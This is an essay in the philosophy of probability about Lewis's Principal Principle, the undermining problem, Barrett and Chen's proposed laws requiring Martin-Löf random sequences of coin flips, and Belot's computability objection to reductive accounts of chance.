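In 1994 Lewis, Ned Hall and Michael Thau published a repair. Lewis had originally counted the theory of chance itself as admissible evidence, as Jenann Ismael recalls in *Raid Dissolving the Big Bad Bug*. In the ten-flip world this looks like a mistake, because "the chance is 1/2" amounts to a report that five of the flips land heads. The New Principle takes that information into account on both sides. If T is the complete theory of chance and ch is the chance function it specifies, then

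Cr(A | T) = ch(A | T).

We should defer to the chance of A conditional on the chance theory being true. The chance of ten heads conditional on exactly five heads is zero, so the contradiction disappears.

The drawback is that flips with a known chance are no longer independent in our credences. Given five heads in ten flips, the probability that the first lands heads is 1/2. If it does, only four of the other nine are heads, so the probability that the second lands heads is 4/9. After five heads in a row, the rest must all be tails. In this world, someone who knows that the coin is fair is right to think that a run of heads makes tails more likely.

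The difference is smaller under the more forgiving rule, which gives a second head a probability of 11/24, or about 0.458. It also shrinks in longer histories. With exactly half a million heads in a million flips, a second head after a first has a probability of 0.4999995. No gambler would notice that difference, so the New Principle makes little practical difference for Lewis. But he does have to give up the idea that, for someone certain a coin is fair, the result of one flip doesn't affect the probability of the next.

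Vranas argues in *Who's Afraid of Undermining?*, against a broad consensus, that the Principal Principle might not contradict Humean supervenience, in which case no repair would be needed. Finn (2014), in *Humean Supervenience Rebugged*, accepts that there is a problem but argues that Lewis misdiagnosed it and that his account therefore still has the bug.

John Roberts and Ismael suggested a different norm, that your credence in A should equal the average of the chances A might have, weighted by your credence in each. This is too demanding in the ten-flip world. Your credence in ten heads would have to equal your credence that the chance of heads is 1, plus 1/1,024 of your credence that it is 1/2, plus some fraction of your credence in each other possible value above zero. But in this world the chance of heads is 1 exactly when all ten flips land heads, so the first two credences are already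 equal and the remaining terms must all be zero. You would therefore have to be certain in advance that all ten flips will land the same way.

Levinstein and Spencer think the New Principle demands too little. Suppose a world contains a single coin flip, and a theory sets the chance of heads at 0.1 if the coin lands heads and 0.9 if it lands tails. If you learn that the chance of heads is 0.1, you can infer that the coin lands heads, so your credence in heads should be 1. The chance of heads, conditional on that same fact, is also 1. You have obeyed the New Principle, even though the theory always gives the actual outcome a chance of only 0.1.

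Levinstein and Spencer therefore study norms of trust that are stronger than the New Principle and weaker than the old one. The simplest is that if the chance of A is at least x, your credence in A should be at least x. The perverse theory breaks this norm, since your credence in heads is 0 when its chance is 0.9. A stronger norm also covers expected values, such as the expected winnings from a bet. They prove results that make it doubtful whether any reasonable credences could meet the stronger norm if events alone fix the chances. With further assumptions, they argue the same for the simpler norm. If they are right, Lewis can make chance and credence consistent only by accepting that chance is a weaker guide than he wanted.

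### Random sequences

Barrett and Chen would change the law instead of the principle. Their law permits only random sequences of flips, so they need an exact definition of randomness for infinite sequences. Von Mises's collectives were an early attempt, but Ville showed that some of them favour heads too persistently to look random. Per Martin-Löf gave a stricter definition in 1966.

A Martin-Löf test is an infinite list of sets of sequences, U₁, U₂, U₃ and so on. A single program must list, for each set, the finite beginnings that put a sequence into it, and a fair coin must produce a sequence in Uₙ with probability at most 2^−n. A sequence fails the test if it belongs to every set on the list. For example, let Uₙ contain the sequences that begin with n heads. A fair coin produces one of these with probability 2^−n, and only the all-heads sequence belongs to every set. The sequence HTHTHT…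 fails another test, and any sequence in which every tenth flip is a head fails a third.

A sequence is Martin-Löf random if it passes every test of this kind. For each test, the set of sequences that fail it has probability zero. Each test needs a program, and all programs fit on one infinite list, so the set of sequences that fail at least one test also has probability zero. A fair coin therefore produces a Martin-Löf random sequence with probability 1.

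An equivalent definition uses description length. A sequence is Martin-Löf random if, for some fixed number c, no initial segment has a description more than c bits shorter than the segment itself. Descriptions here are programs that mark their own ends. Barrett and Chen show why a limit on compression is necessary. A sequence could consist of a thousand heads, a thousand tails, and a thousand real flips of a fair coin, with this pattern repeated for ever using new flips each time. The frequency of heads tends to 1/2, and no program can print the whole sequence, because it contains infinitely many unpredictable stretches. But a short program can supply the regular blocks, which saves nearly two million bits in the first three million flips, and the saving continues to grow.

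Every Martin-Löf random sequence has a limiting frequency of heads of 1/2. Belot notes that every finite string of results also occurs infinitely often, with the limiting frequency expected of a fair coin, and that the proportion of heads rises above 1/2 and falls below it infinitely often. This last property excludes Ville's sequences.

### A law that forbids maverick worlds

In work accepted for publication in 2025, Barrett and Chen propose a law that the infinite sequence of flips is Martin-Löf random with equal frequencies of heads and tails. This law makes all other sequences physically impossible, whereas the usual law gives them a total probability of zero but leaves them possible. Martin-Löf's definition also works for biased coins, so there is a similar law for p = 0.9, or for any other value that a program can calculate to any desired precision. No sequence obeys more than one of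 these laws, so if one of them holds, the complete record settles p, just as the planets' complete motions would settle the gravitational constant.

The new law still permits every finite sequence, because putting a million heads in front of a random sequence gives another random sequence, with a larger c. Any record that people could ever collect, including ten heads in a row, is therefore compatible with both the law for p = 1/2 and the law for p = 0.9. As Barrett and Chen say, someone could accept the law for a fair coin and consistently believe that the next ten flips will all be heads.

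Barrett and Chen think their law eliminates undermining. A history that undermines a chance of 1/2 has the wrong limiting frequency, has no limiting frequency, or follows a pattern simple enough that another law would summarize it better, and their law forbids all three. If undermining histories are impossible, the New Principle requires the same credences as the Principal Principle, so the Principal Principle doesn't need to be replaced.

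They also think it solves a problem about fit. If the flips never end, every value of p strictly between 0 and 1 gives the actual sequence a probability of zero, so a best-system account that ranks summaries by the probability they give to events cannot distinguish p = 1/2 from p = 0.9. The new laws remove the need to compare probabilities, because at most one value of p is compatible with the sequence. The best summary is then the simplest and most informative one that is true.

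I think the answer about fit is stronger than the one about undermining. The contradiction arose in a world of ten flips, where the new law does not apply. In an endless world, the usual law with p = 1/2 already gives probability 1 to the set of sequences with the right frequency. Belot shows that a person can satisfy a version of the Principal Principle without contradiction if every chance law gives probability 1 to the histories in which it holds and the laws can be put in a list. The new law goes further by making sequences with the wrong frequency impossible, but a Humean could have avoided the contradiction in an endless world without it. In a finite world, a Humean needs some other version of the law.

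The proposal may appeal more to people who reject Humean supervenience and think that laws govern events. They have struggled to explain what a chance of 0.2 is, other than a tendency of strength 0.2. The new laws don't need tendencies of different strengths, because they only separate possible histories from impossible ones, as F = ma does. Barrett, Chen and Lopez-Wild (2026), in *Algorithmic Randomness and Physical Typicality*, extend the idea to Bohmian mechanics, a deterministic version of quantum mechanics, by requiring that the initial positions of all particles be Martin-Löf random relative to the usual quantum probabilities.

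### Deriving the Principal Principle

A law about an endless sequence does not by itself determine how confident we should be about the next flip. In October 2025, Barrett and Chen argued that exchangeability can link the law to that confidence, and that the Principal Principle follows.

Suppose Ann is certain that the law for a fair coin holds and that, given the law, her credences are exchangeable. By de Finetti's theorem, her credences are then an average of models with independent flips, weighted by her credences about the limiting frequency. The law entails that this frequency is 1/2, and Ann is certain of the law, so all the weight falls on 1/2. Her credence in any particular sequence of n flips is therefore 2^−n. Her credence in heads on each flip is 1/2 whatever the other flips show, as the Principal Principle requires.

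The same derivation from the usual law would be circular. That law gives a limiting frequency of 1/2 a probability of 1, but it does not entail that frequency. To become certain of the frequency, Ann would need to assume that she should be certain of whatever has a chance of 1, which is already a case of the Principal Principle. Barrett and Chen report that critics have found similar problems in earlier attempts. Richard Pettigrew argued that deferring to chance makes credences more accurate, but his critics say that his standard of accuracy may already assume that credences should defer to chance. Wolfgang Schwarz used a principle of indifference, which is hard to apply to infinite histories.

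The proof uses only the limiting frequency, but randomness matters because it allows Ann's credences to be exchangeable. If the law forbade HTHTHTHTHT as insufficiently random while permitting HTTHHTHTTH, she could not give both the same credence. A law that permits every finite sequence does not force her to treat any two orders differently.

Barrett and Chen also replace exchangeability with their weaker symmetry, which lets them cover some flips that are not independent, such as those in the largest coin-flipping experiment. Under a law that requires randomness relative to a same-side probability of 0.508, Ann's credence that the next flip repeats the last would then be 0.508.

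How much the derivation achieves depends on why Ann should have exchangeable credences. Barrett and Chen regard exchangeability as a precise form of inductive reasoning, which people rely on even though, as Hume argued, nobody can justify it without circularity. Subjectivists can treat exchangeability as reasonable but optional, which makes the Principal Principle optional too. Many believers in chance would say instead that the order of the flips doesn't matter because the chance is the same each time, so they may feel that the derivation starts from something they wanted chance to explain. But the derivation shows that an agent who accepts the law and has exchangeable credences needs no separate rule for deferring to chance.

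#### A history that ends

Barrett and Chen replace the law with two conditions for a world with a finite number W of flips. The frequency of heads must be within √(log W / W) of 1/2, and the shortest description of the whole sequence must be at least W − √W bits long. These limits are partly conventional, since there is no standard definition of randomness for finite sequences.

This law does forbid some finite sequences, such as strict alternation, while permitting most other orders with the same number of heads. Ann's credences are therefore not exactly exchangeable, and they only approximately match those for a fair coin. If W is 2^100, or about 10^30, her credence in heads on any one flip is within 10^−14 of 1/2. The error can grow with the number of flips she considers. By about forty flips, the upper bound on this error is as large as the probability of any particular sequence, so it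 barely constrains her credence in a given sequence.

In the ten-flip world, the limit on the error for a single flip is more than 0.8, which rules nothing out because no credence can differ from 1/2 by more than 0.5. Barrett and Chen suggest that their finite result may be a version of the New Principle. The result works well for histories as long as our universe's, where the New Principle was already nearly harmless, but it does not free the old principle from contradiction in the small world, where the contradiction was easiest to see.

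### Laws that no computation can tell apart

The complete record settles p only if we already assume that one of the new laws holds. A Martin-Löf random sequence obeys the new law for p = 1/2, but the usual law also allows it, both with p = 1/2 and, as a maverick world, with p = 0.6. No record can show that maverick worlds are impossible, because both kinds of law fit every normal-looking world equally well.

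The new law also has close rivals. Claus-Peter Schnorr defined a weaker kind of randomness, which uses only tests where a program can calculate the probability of each set Uₙ. Fewer tests qualify, so a law requiring Schnorr randomness allows more sequences than one requiring Martin-Löf randomness. Yet, as Barrett and Chen acknowledge, no program could determine from the flips which law was true, even if it could go on reading them for ever. The chance of heads is 1/2 on both laws, so this matters mainly to anyone who wants the record to settle which histories are possible.

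One may also ask why a law of nature should refer to computer programs. Barrett and Chen answer that the theory of computation gives the best available account of what it means for a sequence to have no pattern, and that a better account might lead to a better law.

Another difficulty is that the new law makes the flips depend on each other as a whole. Any finite number of flips can land heads, but they cannot all land heads. If chances produce the results one flip at a time, it is hard to see what would prevent them all from landing heads. Philosophers including Richard Jeffrey, Hájek and Antony Eagle have raised similar objections to theories on which a coin has a propensity to produce a certain long-run frequency.

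Barrett and Chen reply that the dependence never shows up in a finite number of flips. No finite set of results makes any other finite set impossible, and no gambler with a computer could profit from the dependence. They prefer to think of the law as a constraint on the whole history instead of something that produces each flip, and they compare it to Einstein's equations for gravity, which constrain all of space and time together. This makes the law consistent, but it gives up the picture that led many people to believe in chance, in which a coin carries its chance from flip to flip and is free to land either way each time.

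### Belot's objection

Belot raises a problem for reductive accounts of chance, on which the events fix the chances. If such an account is correct and rational people must obey the Principal Principle, then people or machines should be able to have credences that obey it. At a minimum, a program should be able to calculate those credences. Belot proves that no program can do this for plausible best-system accounts of endless flips.

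He assumes that every sequence a program can print has some chance law, since the program is a finite and complete summary of the sequence. He also assumes that a sequence must be Martin-Löf random relative to its own chance law. The chance law of a printable sequence must therefore give that entire infinite sequence a positive probability, as a law that predicts every result does. To obey the Principal Principle, a person must then give some initial credence to each printable sequence. Anyone who does so will eventually learn to predict whichever one occurs, because the alternatives lose credence as the results come in.

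Suppose a program calculates the person's credences. A second program can use it to print tails until the person thinks another tail is more likely than not, then print a head, and start again. If the person keeps coming to expect tails, they are wrong each time. If at some point they stop expecting tails for good, the rest of the sequence is all tails and they never learn this. Either way, they fail to learn a sequence that a program can print, so their credences did not obey the Principal Principle. This is a variant of an argument Hilary Putnam published in 1963.

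A similar proof shows that, for coins with a fixed bias, no program can calculate credences that give positive weight to every computable value of p. Replacing the old principle with the New Principle does not help in either case.

Belot considers several responses. A best-system theorist could say that very complex printable sequences have no chance laws, but any cutoff would be somewhat arbitrary, since one could always add a few more sequences without causing trouble. The norm could instead require only that a person's predictions approach the chances as the flips accumulate. The uniform prior behind Laplace's rule meets this weaker norm for every fixed bias, but no computable prior meets it for every printable sequence.

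The objection limits what someone could have believed before accepting a particular law. It does not refute Barrett and Chen's derivation, which begins with someone who already accepts one. Nobody with computable credences could give some credence to the new law for every computable p and also match their credences to the chance under each version of the law. Someone who considers only values of p that are ratios of whole numbers avoids the problem, because a program can list them all. But that person would give no credence to a law with p = 1/√2, even if the complete record of flips had exactly that frequency.
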